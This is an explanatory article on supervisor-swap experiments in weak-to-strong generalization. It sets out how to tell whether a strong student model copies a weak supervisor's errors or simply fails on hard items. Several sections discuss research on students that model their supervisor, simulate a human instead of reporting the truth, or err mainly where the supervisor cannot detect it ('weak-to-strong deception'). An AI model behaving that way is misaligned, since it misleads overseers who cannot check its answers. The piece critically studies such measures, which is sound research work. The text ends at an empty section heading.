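# Swapping weak supervisors with different blind spots to find out what a student model's errors follow

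## What does swapping supervisors test?

Developers often train a capable AI model on judgments from a person or model less capable than it is. A person may grade answers they cannot fully check, or a small model may label the training data for a larger one. The less capable party is the weak supervisor, and the model that learns from its judgments is the strong student. The student often does worst on the examples that its supervisor judges badly. It may have learned the supervisor's errors from the labels, or the examples may be so hard that both fail on them independently. A supervisor swap is an experiment for telling these explanations apart. Researchers train the same student under supervisors that err on different examples, or have a new supervisor judge a student it did not help train, and check whether the student's errors shift to different examples.

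In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 test questions, 500 in chemistry and 500 in law, each with a proposed answer to be marked right or wrong. Supervisor C is weaker at chemistry, marking 70% of the chemistry answers and 90% of the law answers correctly. Supervisor L is weaker at law, marking 90% of the chemistry answers and 70% of the law answers correctly. Both are therefore equally accurate overall, with 800 of the 1,000 marked correctly. The developer trains one copy of a strong model on C's labels and an identical copy on L's, then tests both against the true labels. Each copy gets 11% of the questions wrong.

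If chemistry is simply harder for this model, both copies should do worse in chemistry by about the same amount. If the errors come from the supervisors, C's student should do worse in chemistry and L's student in law.

| Source of the errors | C's student | L's student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard examples | 16% wrong in chemistry, 6% in law | 16% wrong in chemistry, 6% in law |
| The supervisor | 16% wrong in chemistry, 6% in law | 6% wrong in chemistry, 16% in law |

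C's student has the same results in both rows, so only L's student distinguishes them. Overall accuracy doesn't, because it is 89% in all four cells. Real results would rarely be this clean, since a student can err in chemistry partly because chemistry is hard and partly because its supervisor misled it. The swap contrast, a difference of differences between the two students, is the usual way to separate these two effects.

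The supervisors should be equally accurate because a student trained on worse labels might do worse everywhere, which would blur the comparison. Two equally accurate supervisors can still affect a student very differently. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on how to choose weak supervisors, divides a supervisor's error into a part that passes to the student and a part that the student filters out. In one of its examples, a supervisor has a large error, but the student filters out nearly all of it. A developer who cared about the resulting student would strongly favor that supervisor, even though going by raw error would mean almost discarding it.

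### The weak-to-strong set-up

Such experiments usually follow a setup from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models did not exist yet, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. Researchers take a small model that has already learned from a large body of general data and fine-tune it (train it further) on correct labels for one task. This is the weak supervisor.
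2. The weak supervisor labels fresh examples, ones that were absent from its own training. Some of these labels are wrong.
3. The researchers fine-tune a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This truth-trained student is the baseline, and its errors are errors that no supervisor caused.

All three models then face a further set of examples for which the researchers know the right answers.

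Step 2 uses fresh data because a model may label examples from its own training much better than other examples, and the student would then see few of the errors that the experiment is about. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the design with openly available models, uses four separate sets of data. The supervisor trains on the first set, which has correct labels, and the student trains on the second, which has the supervisor's labels. The third set is used to decide when to stop the student's training, and the fourth is used for the final test, with correct labels. The third set needs the supervisor's labels because no better labels would be available with a real weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues consider it a kind of cheating to stop training when the student does best against the correct labels, and regard this as useful only for diagnosis.

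Performance gap recovered is the standard summary of the outcome. It is the student's gain over its supervisor, divided by the gain that correct labels would have brought. If the supervisor scores 80%, the student 89% and the truth-trained student 95%, then:

(89 − 80) / (95 − 80) = 9 / 15 = 0.6

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it matches a student trained on the true labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, still uses this measure as the target for AI agents that search for better ways to train a student on weak labels.

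As EleutherAI points out, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, would score 0. But a score of 0 doesn't prove imitation, because a student could also match C's 80% by making 200 mistakes of its own on questions that C gets right. Similarly, a score of 0.6 doesn't show where the missing 0.4 lies. In the invented case, both students recover 0.6 of the gap under either explanation, so finding out what the errors follow requires examining them example by example.

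### Blind spots and hard examples

A blind spot is a set of examples that a supervisor judges wrongly. The supervisor may accept wrong answers (false acceptance) or reject right ones (false rejection). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the errors that automatic checkers make when they supply rewards for training, calls these false positives and false negatives. It defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers accepted and the false negative rate as the share of right answers rejected.

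Two supervisors can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 proposed answers are right and each supervisor misjudges 200. One might accept 200 wrong answers, for a false-acceptance rate of 40% and a false-rejection rate of zero. The other might reject 200 right answers, which would reverse those rates. Both are 80% accurate, but a student that followed the first would put forward wrong answers, while a student that followed the second would give up correct ones. What counts as a right answer also depends partly on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that if the developer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct final answer, then a correct answer reached through flawed steps also counts as a false positive.

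*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses "blind spot" only for a kind of question on which a judge rejects right answers, and treats the wrong answers that a judge rewards as a separate matter. A judge is a supervisor that scores the student's own answers instead of giving it labels. The judges in the paper give each answer a probability of being correct and accept it only if that probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is strict, a judge can reject an answer that it rates as very likely right. So a blind spot is defined by the supervisor's verdicts and need not come from ignorance.

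A blind spot also need not match a topic. In the invented case, C's blind spot is 150 chemistry questions and 50 law questions, and L's is 50 chemistry questions and 150 law questions. To find these sets, researchers have both supervisors mark the test questions too, and keep those marks out of the students' training. The questions that C gets wrong and L gets right are C's private blind spot. If the two supervisors err independently within each subject, they share 15 errors in chemistry (500 × 0.3 × 0.1) and 15 in law, which leaves each with a private blind spot of 170 questions. Both supervisors give the same wrong verdict on the 30 shared questions, so swapping supervisors should change little there.

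A student can carry its supervisor's blind spot to new questions only if the supervisor's errors follow a pattern that the student can learn from the examples. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends on nothing in the question or the answer except whether the answer is right. Suppose C's mistakes within chemistry were random in this sense. Its student would get noisier supervision in chemistry and might well do somewhat worse there than L's student, but nothing would lead it to fail on the particular chemistry questions that C gets wrong.

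The rival explanation is item difficulty, meaning how likely the student is to err on an example regardless of who supervised it. How hard a question is for the supervisor is at best a rough guide to how hard it is for the student. The truth-trained student gives a more direct estimate. If it also fails on a chemistry question, C's labels are not needed to explain why C's student fails there.

### Reporting the truth or simulating the human

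The worry behind these experiments is older than the weak-to-strong set-up. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked how people could get a model to report what it knows about things they cannot check. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and one part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People choose plans by looking at the forecast video. But under some plans, the video ends with a diamond on its pedestal even though a thief has taken the real one and left a copy. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the theft took place. So the developers add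 a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training if the human labels are correct, because they would give identical answers on every training case. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator. It converts the predictor's information into human terms and reports what the person should believe. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person who watched the video would believe and reports that. The two differ only where a person would get the answer wrong, which is where an honest answer matters most. If the human labels contain a mistake, training favours the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake.

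Most of the 2021 report assumes correct labels. According to the report, imperfect data had promising remedies, and training could produce the simulator even without any mistakes to copy. An appendix on label errors argues that the tolerable error rate depends on how much data an honest reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train it, error rates well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. Supervisor C's error rate is far higher, at one label in five. Supervisor swaps test the case where labels contain errors, so the supervisor's verdict sometimes differs from the truth in the training data and the student can lower its training loss by copying the supervisor.

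On that reasoning, C's student should become a copy of C. Burns and colleagues agree that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered of 0. But real training stops long before that, and a pretrained student starts with what it learned in pretraining. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Theory alone is not enough to predict whether the evidence or the prior will prevail for a given kind of error, so an experiment is needed.

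The 2021 report considers a similar change of labeller. An observer who only watches the video is replaced by the person who operated the vault and deliberately tried to fool the observer. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives wrong answers in training and is penalized. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, one who checks for every trick a human operator could devise. That reporter does as well in training as an honest one but still misses any tampering beyond human understanding. Swapping supervisors C and L has the same limit. It can expose a student's dependence on errors that only one of them makes, but not on errors they share.

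### Imitation and supervisor modelling

A student engages in supervisor modelling if it represents what its supervisor will accept and answers accordingly, instead of aiming at the truth. The human simulator is the pure case. Imitation is a weaker claim. A student imitates if it reproduces patterns in the supervisor's labels, whether or not it represents the supervisor or has a goal. Suppose C tends to accept any chemistry answer worked out to several decimal places. A student that imitates C has learned that precise-looking chemistry answers are right. A student that models C estimates both whether an answer is right and whether C will accept it, and goes by the second estimate.

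Burns and colleagues do not make this distinction. They describe imitation as predicting how the weak supervisor would have classified each example, and they link it directly to the human simulator. They measure agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same verdict, with separate counts for the examples the supervisor gets wrong. This measure compares only outputs, so a student with a learned habit about decimal places and a student with a model of C could agree with C on exactly the same questions.

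A swap also relies on the student's outputs. Imitation and supervisor modelling both predict that C's student will err in C's private blind spot and L's student in L's, while item difficulty predicts that the errors will stay on the same items under either supervisor. The swap therefore first separates item difficulty from the other two explanations taken together. If the errors do move, we would still need other evidence to tell whether the student is acting strategically.

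Even if a student's errors stay the same when one small supervisor is swapped for another, the student might still follow a person's blind spots. Burns and colleagues warn that today's strong models may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably have detailed representations of how people behave.

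## Why can errors under one supervisor not settle the question?

### Agreement with a supervisor's mistakes

With only one supervisor, researchers can still measure how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family, using language problems, chess puzzles and reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. After plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This pattern appeared on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

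On a task with two possible verdicts, agreement depends on shared mistakes in a simple way:

agreement = supervisor's accuracy + errors both make − errors only the student makes

In the invented case, supervisor C was 80% accurate and its student got 11% of the questions wrong. If both got 9% of the questions wrong and only the student got the other 2% wrong, the two would agree on 80 + 9 − 2 = 87% of the questions. So when agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student shares more mistakes with its supervisor than it makes alone. Burns and colleagues concluded that their students were imitating some of their supervisors' errors.

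Burns and colleagues then compared students of different sizes and found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. The trend was especially strong when they counted only the examples the supervisor got wrong. This surprised them, since a larger student has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little fine-tuning data.

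But both patterns can appear without copying. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are hard and 800 are easy. The supervisor gets 60% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones wrong, which makes 200 errors and an accuracy of 80%. A student trained on correct labels gets 30% of the hard questions wrong and none of the easy ones. If the two err independently within the hard questions, they share 200 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 36 errors, and the student makes another 24 alone. They agree on the 776 questions both get right and the 36 both get wrong, which is 81.2% of the total and higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The student also fails on 18% of the questions the supervisor gets wrong, but only 3% of those it gets right.

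A larger truth-trained student that gets only 10% of the hard questions wrong would share 12 errors with the supervisor. It would therefore fail on 6% of the supervisor's mistakes, compared with 18% for the smaller student. This reproduces the trend of larger students sharing fewer of the supervisor's errors, although neither student learned anything from the supervisor.

### The missing truth-trained student

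The same problem came up in an online argument about how much harm copied errors do. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between two invented characters, an optimist and a pessimist about AI alignment. In the comments, one reader tried to work out from the charts in Burns and colleagues' paper how many of a student's errors came from its supervisor. The reader's figures were rough:

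- The supervisor is right on about 60% of the examples. The student disagrees with it on about 10% of these, so the student is wrong by itself on 6% of all examples.
- The supervisor is wrong on the other 40%. The student agrees with it on about 70% of these, so both are wrong on 28% of all examples.

The student is therefore wrong on 34% of all examples, and the reader blamed the supervisor's errors for 28 of those percentage points. The 70% was a middle value, because agreement on the supervisor's mistakes varied a lot with student size.

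Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that this assumes the student would otherwise have been right on every example that the supervisor got wrong. There is no reason to expect that, because some examples are harder than others and two models with similar origins can share quirks. Their errors should be correlated even if both learn from correct labels. In the extreme case, where the student is about as large as its supervisor, training it on correct labels would produce roughly the same model as the supervisor. The two would then share nearly all their errors, and the weak labels would explain almost none of them. The commenter was more worried by another experiment in the paper, which used supervisors with easily predictable errors.

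The missing quantity is the truth-trained student's error rate on the examples the supervisor gets wrong. If that rate were 50%, 20 of the 28 points of error would occur even with correct labels, so the weak labels would account for 8. If it were 70%, the weak labels would account for none.

The overall accuracy of a truth-trained student gives a rough lower limit on how much the weak labels explain. Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82% for fine-tuning on correct labels, over a subset of their language tasks, which leaves errors on 18% of examples. Even if all of those errors fell where the supervisor is wrong, 28 − 18 = 10 points would remain for the weak labels to explain. The calculation combines averages over different tasks and models, so the 10 is not a measurement, but it suggests that the objection lowers the reader's estimate without reducing it to zero.

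Burns and colleagues have firmer evidence that weak labels do damage, because they also compared the same student at different points in training and under different training losses. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy on reward modelling often rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. Hard examples don't become harder during training, so the later labels must have done some harm. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, although picking the best of several noisy test results overstates this slightly. They also added a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions, including ones that contradict the supervisor. Students trained this way agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because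 they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes, which shows that the same student could have avoided some of them.

An example that a student could have got right may still be fairly hard. Poor labels may make a student less reliable on all moderately difficult examples, and its supervisor probably gets many of those wrong. The student would then lose accuracy in its supervisor's blind spot without having learned anything particular to that supervisor. A student trained on correct labels can't show which examples the weakly supervised student would get wrong whichever poor supervisor it had.

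### The deception score

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) suspected that a strong student might behave well on examples its supervisor understands and badly on examples that only the student understands. They looked for this pattern, which is more specific than shared errors, and called it weak-to-strong deception.

Yang and colleagues' supervisors judged harmlessness by picking which of two replies to a prompt people had preferred as less harmful. A wrong choice is both a false acceptance of the worse reply and a false rejection of the better one. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the small and the large model on 4,000 pairs with correct labels. The small model became the supervisor, and the large one served as the truth-trained student. They counted a model as knowing an example if it gave the better reply a confidence of at least 0.75.

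This divides the examples into four regions. Suppose that the student now has to satisfy a second goal that conflicts with harmlessness, and loses some accuracy on harmlessness as a result. Yang and colleagues call the loss a conflict tax, and they argue that it should reach the regions in this order:

| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student knows | Third | Last |
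| Student does not know | Second | First |

The top right region should come last because the student has the knowledge to get those examples right and the supervisor couldn't detect its mistakes. The region covers more than blind spots, since a supervisor that chooses the better reply with a confidence of 0.6 still counts as not knowing.

Yang and colleagues trained the student in three ways:

1. **No conflict.** The student learns only from the supervisor's judgments of harmlessness.
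2. **Explicit conflict.** The loss has an extra term, with a weight of 0.5. Whenever the student's confidence in the less harmful reply is below 0.5, this term pushes it further toward the harmful one.
3. **Implicit conflict.** The student also learns from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons of helpfulness, which can pull against harmlessness.

The deception score is the share of the conflict tax that falls in the top right region. Let A(x) be the confidence that the student trained without a conflict gives to the better reply on example x, and let B(x) be the same for the student trained with one. Let S(x) and W(x) be the confidences of the truth-trained student and the supervisor. Then:

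R = {x : S(x) ≥ 0.75 and W(x) < 0.75}

deception score = |{x in R : A(x) ≥ 0.5 and B(x) < 0.5}| / |{x : A(x) ≥ 0.5 and B(x) < 0.5}|

If the conflict turned 100 right answers into wrong ones and 30 of them were in R, the score would be 0.3.

In the reward-modelling experiments, which used GPT-2 and OPT models, every score was around 0.2 or higher. Some exceeded 0.5, especially when the supervisor was GPT-2-Base, the smallest model. Scores rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger. The pattern was similar when students learned only which reply the supervisor had picked, without seeing its confidence, and with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Moving the 0.75 threshold to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85 didn't change it either. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so random variation between runs could account for some of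 the differences.

They treat any positive score as a sign of deception because they would not expect the conflict tax to reach R at all. That standard is too strict, because if the conflict spoiled right answers at random and 30% of them were in R, the score would be about 0.3. A stronger student also knows more, so R grows and the score should rise with it.

Yang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the score with R's share of all test examples as the student became stronger, with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor. The score grew faster than R's share, particularly under explicit conflict. They concluded that R's growth explains only a limited part of the increase in the score, and that the main cause is probably that stronger students are more prone to deceive.

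This comparison rules out a purely random loss, but a conflicting goal should first spoil the answers that the student gets right by a small margin. R could hold 30% of all examples and 60% of those narrow ones, which would explain a score of 0.6 without deception. The supervisor's labels in R are uncertain or wrong, so a student that learned from them would probably be less confident there. A stronger student might have wide margins almost everywhere else, which would concentrate its narrow answers in R even more. The explicit conflict would make this problem worse because its extra term acts only where the student's confidence has already dropped below 0.5.

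One of Yang and colleagues' own experiments counts against part of this explanation. They trained students only on correct labels that the supervisor had given with high confidence, and this did not reduce the deception scores, so the effect does not require wrong labels. They suggest that a student may infer where its supervisor is strong from the mix of examples it receives. A simpler possibility is that the filter removes most training examples from the areas where the supervisor is weak, which would leave the student with small margins there anyway. Comparing the students' confidence inside and outside R before adding the conflict would help decide between these explanations.

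### Without a conflicting goal

Yang and colleagues also looked for deception when the student had no second goal. They took the examples that the truth-trained student got right and the student trained on weak labels got wrong, and calculated the share that fell in R. They call this share the absolute deception score.

Unlike the 28% estimate, this measure has a baseline. If an example is too hard for the student even with correct labels, the truth-trained student also gets it wrong, and the example is excluded. Most scores were still well above zero, and they rose with the capability gap between student and supervisor.

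But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate two possible causes of these scores. As the student becomes stronger, more of the supervisor's wrong labels fall on examples that the student knows. A student that simply learned to imitate those labels would make more errors in R. So would a student that actively deceived its supervisor, which would require it to do something like model the supervisor.

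For this reason, they concentrate on the experiments with a conflict, where the student trained without one is the reference. Both students learn from the same weak labels, so the comparison removes the errors that the labels alone cause. It doesn't remove any loss of confidence caused by the labels, which could by itself give a student small margins in R.

### Why supervisors of different sizes are not a swap

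Yang and colleagues trained the same students under GPT-2 supervisors of four sizes, and Burns and colleagues used supervisors from one family in a wide range of sizes. Both groups might seem to have already run a supervisor swap and to need only a different analysis of the results.

A larger supervisor tends to correct a smaller one's mistakes without making many new ones. If 1,000 questions are ranked from easiest to hardest, a small supervisor might get the hardest 400 wrong and a larger one the hardest 250. The larger supervisor's blind spot is then nested inside the smaller one's. Only the small supervisor has a private blind spot, made up of the 150 questions that it alone gets wrong.

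Suppose the small supervisor's student does worse on those 150 questions than the larger supervisor's student. It may have copied the small supervisor's errors, which the other student never saw. But the questions are also moderately hard, and 40% of the small supervisor's labels were wrong, compared with 25% of the larger supervisor's. Poorer training in general could also lower the student's accuracy on those questions.

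With supervisors C and L, researchers could settle this by also checking the questions in L's blind spot but not C's. But when one supervisor's blind spot lies entirely within the other's, there are no questions on which the larger supervisor's student should do worse. One of the two sets in the swap contrast is therefore empty, and the contrast can't be calculated. The student's errors can only extend further or less far down the ranking.

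Neither group measured how far real supervisors are nested, so this remains an open question. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which the weak model supervised a medium-sized model, which then supervised the strong student. Deception scores fell somewhat, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the medium model knew some of the cases that the weak one didn't. Nesting also requires that the medium model rarely fail where the weak one succeeds, which the experiment doesn't address.

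A larger supervisor's errors are unlikely to nest perfectly within a smaller one's, because the smaller one will sometimes guess correctly on a question that the larger one gets wrong. But if these exceptions depend only on lucky guesses, they have no pattern for a student to learn. Models from different families may have more distinct errors, but their mistakes can also be similar, and a difference in size does not guarantee distinct errors.

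### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A more recent measure uses confidence to look for errors that the supervisor couldn't have taught. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) defines blind-spot deception as the share of a student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. At the main threshold, the student's confidence in the better reply is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The definition leaves out cases where both are confidently wrong. As with Yang and colleagues' measure, "blind spot" here means that the supervisor is uncertain, and it may well still choose the better reply.

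The supervisor was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the student was one with 8 billion. Osooli and colleagues trained each of them either by fine-tuning on preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations. They tried all four on two public collections of reply pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with 5,000 test pairs from each. They also report a broader measure that includes the cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of the student's errors on which both were confidently wrong:

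| Supervisor's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF: supervisor unsure | PKU-SafeRLHF: both confidently wrong | HH-RLHF: supervisor unsure | HH-RLHF: both confidently wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.115 |
| Fine-tuning → reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| Reinforcement learning → fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.092 |
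| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.227 |

Osooli and colleagues' main finding is that students whose confidence had higher variance showed more blind-spot deception, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across eight results. They estimated the variance by repeating the supervisor's labelling three times. The correlation was still 0.89 without the extreme value of 0.457. They call the finding exploratory because there are only eight results, all from Llama models, and they say their measure does not definitively prove strategic intent.

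The objection about hard examples also applies to this measure. A supervisor is likely to be unsure about an example because the example is hard, and Osooli and colleagues have no student trained on correct labels to show which of these errors would have happened anyway. They present this as a practical advantage, since their measure can be used without training such a model, but without one they can't answer the objection.

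Requiring the supervisor to be unsure doesn't rule out copying either. The supervisor labels each training pair by choosing one reply, so a choice made with 0.55 confidence produces the same label as one made with 0.99. The student can therefore learn to be confident about something its supervisor only guessed.

The results have two further problems. The students chose the wrong reply on between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs (47% to 56%), and it is hard to say what a student's errors follow if its choices are about as accurate as coin flips. The supervisors were also unsure about nearly every pair. Their confidence clustered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12 to 0.13, so if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about 95% of the test pairs fall between 0.25 and 0.75. In that case, the measure mostly counts how often the student is confidently wrong, regardless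 of the supervisor's output.

Even those standard deviations should be treated with some caution. Osooli and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.117 for the student with the score of 0.457. But by their counts, at least 462 of its 5,000 confidence scores are below 0.10 and at least 898 are below 0.20, which would require a standard deviation of at least 0.15.

If the supervisors' figures are right, the shared confident errors are more interesting than the main measure. In six of the eight results, more of the student's confident errors fell where the supervisor was confidently wrong than where it was unsure, even though the supervisor was rarely confident. This looks like inheritance, but it could also come from pretraining. Both models are Llamas, and the confidence score depends on how probable a model finds the wording of each reply, so both could have learned to favour the same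 badly chosen replies before the student saw any of the supervisor's labels.

One comparison comes close to a swap. It involves two students trained by reinforcement learning, one with a fine-tuned supervisor and the other with a reinforcement-learned supervisor. The supervisors are the same size, so the nesting problem may be less severe. The student with the reinforcement-learned supervisor scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.457 against 0.019) but lower on HH-RLHF (0.073 against 0.162). Osooli and colleagues infer that the supervisor's training affects where the blind spots arise. However, they scored each student only against its own supervisor's uncertainty. A higher score could mean either that the student's errors moved to different examples, or that they stayed on the same examples and the supervisor was unsure about more of them. To find out, they would need to score both students on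 the examples where only one supervisor is unsure, and again on those where only the other is.

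## How does a swap separate the supervisor's errors from hard examples?

A supervisor swap trains one copy of the student with supervisor J and another with supervisor K, then scores each copy against both supervisors. The training questions, their order and all other settings stay the same, so any difference between the copies comes from the change of supervisor or from chance variation in training.

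Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, paired each of six teachers with each of five students in this way. Their models identify the particle that produced a jet, a narrow spray of particles in a collider. They fixed the training settings in advance for all 30 pairings and report that students repeat even mistakes that only their own teacher makes. Most of these teachers are larger and more accurate than the students, the reverse of the weak-to-strong set-up, but the comparison works the same way.

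### Four cells of test items

The test items fall into four cells, depending on whether each supervisor's mark matches the right answer. The last column uses the numbers from the invented case of supervisors C and L, with C in the role of J and L in the role of K.

| Cell | J's verdict | K's verdict | Items out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J-only (J's private blind spot) | Wrong | Right | 170 |
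| K-only (K's private blind spot) | Right | Wrong | 170 |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |
| Neither | Right | Right | 630 |

If J-only items are simply hard, both students should err on them equally often. If students follow their supervisors, J's student should err on them more often than K's. The same reasoning applies to K-only items, with J and K swapped.

The other two cells can't separate the explanations. Where both supervisors are wrong, both students should do badly under either explanation, and where neither is wrong, there is no supervisor error for the students to follow. The "neither" cell is still a useful check, because a large difference between the students there means that one of them is worse in general or has extended its supervisor's mistake to items the supervisor gets right.

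Questions with several wrong options are an exception, because J and K may both be wrong but choose different options. Researchers can then check whose wrong option each student picks. *HuluOPD* (2026), in which small medical models learned from specialist models, shows why the comparison with another student matters. When teacher and student were both wrong, the two students chose the teacher's wrong option in 72% and 65% of cases, but they had already done so in 55% and 44% of cases before learning anything from the teacher. Some wrong options are likely choices for any model, so a swap would compare how often J's student picks J's wrong option with how often K's student picks it.

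Items can be sorted wrongly if a supervisor's verdicts are unstable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides human labelling errors into parts due to the item, the annotator and the circumstances in which the annotator worked. If J would mark an item wrongly today but correctly tomorrow, the item ends up in the J-only cell by chance and makes the comparison less informative. Having each supervisor mark the items several times and keeping only those with stable verdicts reduces this problem.

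### Deriving the swap contrast

Suppose a student's error rate on a set of items is the difficulty of those items, plus an extra amount e if its own supervisor gets them wrong. Let a be the difficulty of the J-only items and b the difficulty of the K-only items. The error rates are then:

| | J-only items | K-only items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J's student | a + e | b |
| K's student | a | b + e |

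J's student errs more on J-only than on K-only items by (a + e) − b. For K's student, the same difference is a − (b + e). The swap contrast subtracts the second from the first:

[(a + e) − b] − [a − (b + e)] = 2e

The difficulty of each set of items cancels, so the J-only items can be much harder than the K-only items without affecting the result. The result is 2e rather than e because each student contributes the effect once. A general weakness in one student also cancels if it raises that student's error rate by the same amount on both sets.

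Here is an invented example:

| | J-only items | K-only items | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J's student | 50% wrong | 12% wrong | +38 points |
| K's student | 22% wrong | 34% wrong | −12 points |

The contrast is 38 − (−12) = 50 points, so e averages 25 points. With only J's student, a researcher might have blamed J for the whole 38-point difference. But K's student gets 22% of the J-only items wrong even though K judged them correctly, which shows that those items are harder.

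Comparing the students on one cell at a time gives the same 50 points in total. J's student does worse than K's by 28 points on J-only items, and K's student does worse than J's by 22 points on K-only items. A general weakness in either student cancels only when these two gaps are added, so the gaps can't be read as the separate effects of J's errors and K's errors. If K's student were 5 points worse everywhere, J's errors would account for 33 points and K's for 17.

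Now suppose J's student has the same results, but K's student gets 55% of the J-only items and 17% of the K-only items wrong. Its difference is also 38 points, so the contrast is zero. J's student still errs more than four times as often on the J-only items as on the K-only items, but we can't tell from this whether it copied J's errors, because K's student shows the same 38-point difference even though K judged the J-only items correctly.

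The contrast detects only influence that differs between the two private blind spots, so a contrast of zero doesn't prove that the supervisors had no influence. If J's errors lead its student to a broad mistake that covers the J-only and K-only items alike, the student's error rates on both sets rise together and the effect cancels out, as difficulty does.

Yue and Vance applied this contrast to false rejections by counting how often a student declines to give correct answers that only one of two judges rejects. The contrast was positive for nearly every pair of judges at their strictest setting.

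### Leaving one supervisor out

When developers pool labels from many people or models, no student learns from a single supervisor. They can instead train one student with a given supervisor in the pool and another without it. Suppose five supervisors, including L, which is weak at law, each label a fifth of the training questions. The first student learns from all five. For the second, the other four supervisors relabel L's share to keep the amount of training data the same. L is then a held-out supervisor for the second student, and L's labels serve only to find the test items that L alone gets wrong.

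If the first student gets 30% of those items wrong and the second gets 22% wrong, including L in training appears to raise the error rate by 8 percentage points. Researchers should also compare the two students on items that all five supervisors judge correctly. If the first student is also 2 points worse there, part of the 8-point gap probably comes from poorer labels in general. Repeating the procedure with each supervisor left out in turn shows whether the effect is specific to L.

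An item that L gets wrong is less likely to be hard for everyone if four other supervisors judge it correctly than if only one does, so using four gives a cleaner measure of L's private blind spot. But the effect will usually be smaller than in a two-supervisor swap, because the student receives mostly good evidence on L's weak topics. Four-fifths of the labels on those topics come from supervisors that don't share L's weakness. If the developer combines the supervisors by majority vote on every question, L's private errors never reach the student. A null result is therefore weaker evidence with five supervisors than in a two-supervisor swap.

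An early version of this design comes from research on the people who write test questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a language model on examples from all but one of a dataset's writers and tested it on examples from the remaining writer. In roughly half the cases, accuracy was lower than on a random split of the same size. They recognized that the lower accuracy was ambiguous, because some writers produce harder questions than others.

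To test whether a missing writer's questions were hard or just unfamiliar, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were hard, adding a few of them to training should make little difference. On two of the three datasets, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive writers, so the model had lacked exposure to their habits. On the third, accuracy barely changed, which suggested that the questions were hard. Adding a writer's correctly labeled examples should improve accuracy on that writer's questions, but in a supervisor experiment, adding L's labels should reduce accuracy on the questions that L misjudges.

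The designs lead to these predictions:

| Design | What researchers compare | If errors follow item difficulty | If errors follow the supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One supervisor | J's student on items J gets wrong and on items J gets right | More errors where J is wrong | More errors where J is wrong |
| Swap | J's and K's students on J-only and K-only items | Same difference for both students, contrast of zero | Each student does worse in its own supervisor's private blind spot, contrast of 2e |
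| Leave one out | Students trained with and without L, on items only L gets wrong | No change | Fewer errors without L |

### What a truth-trained student adds

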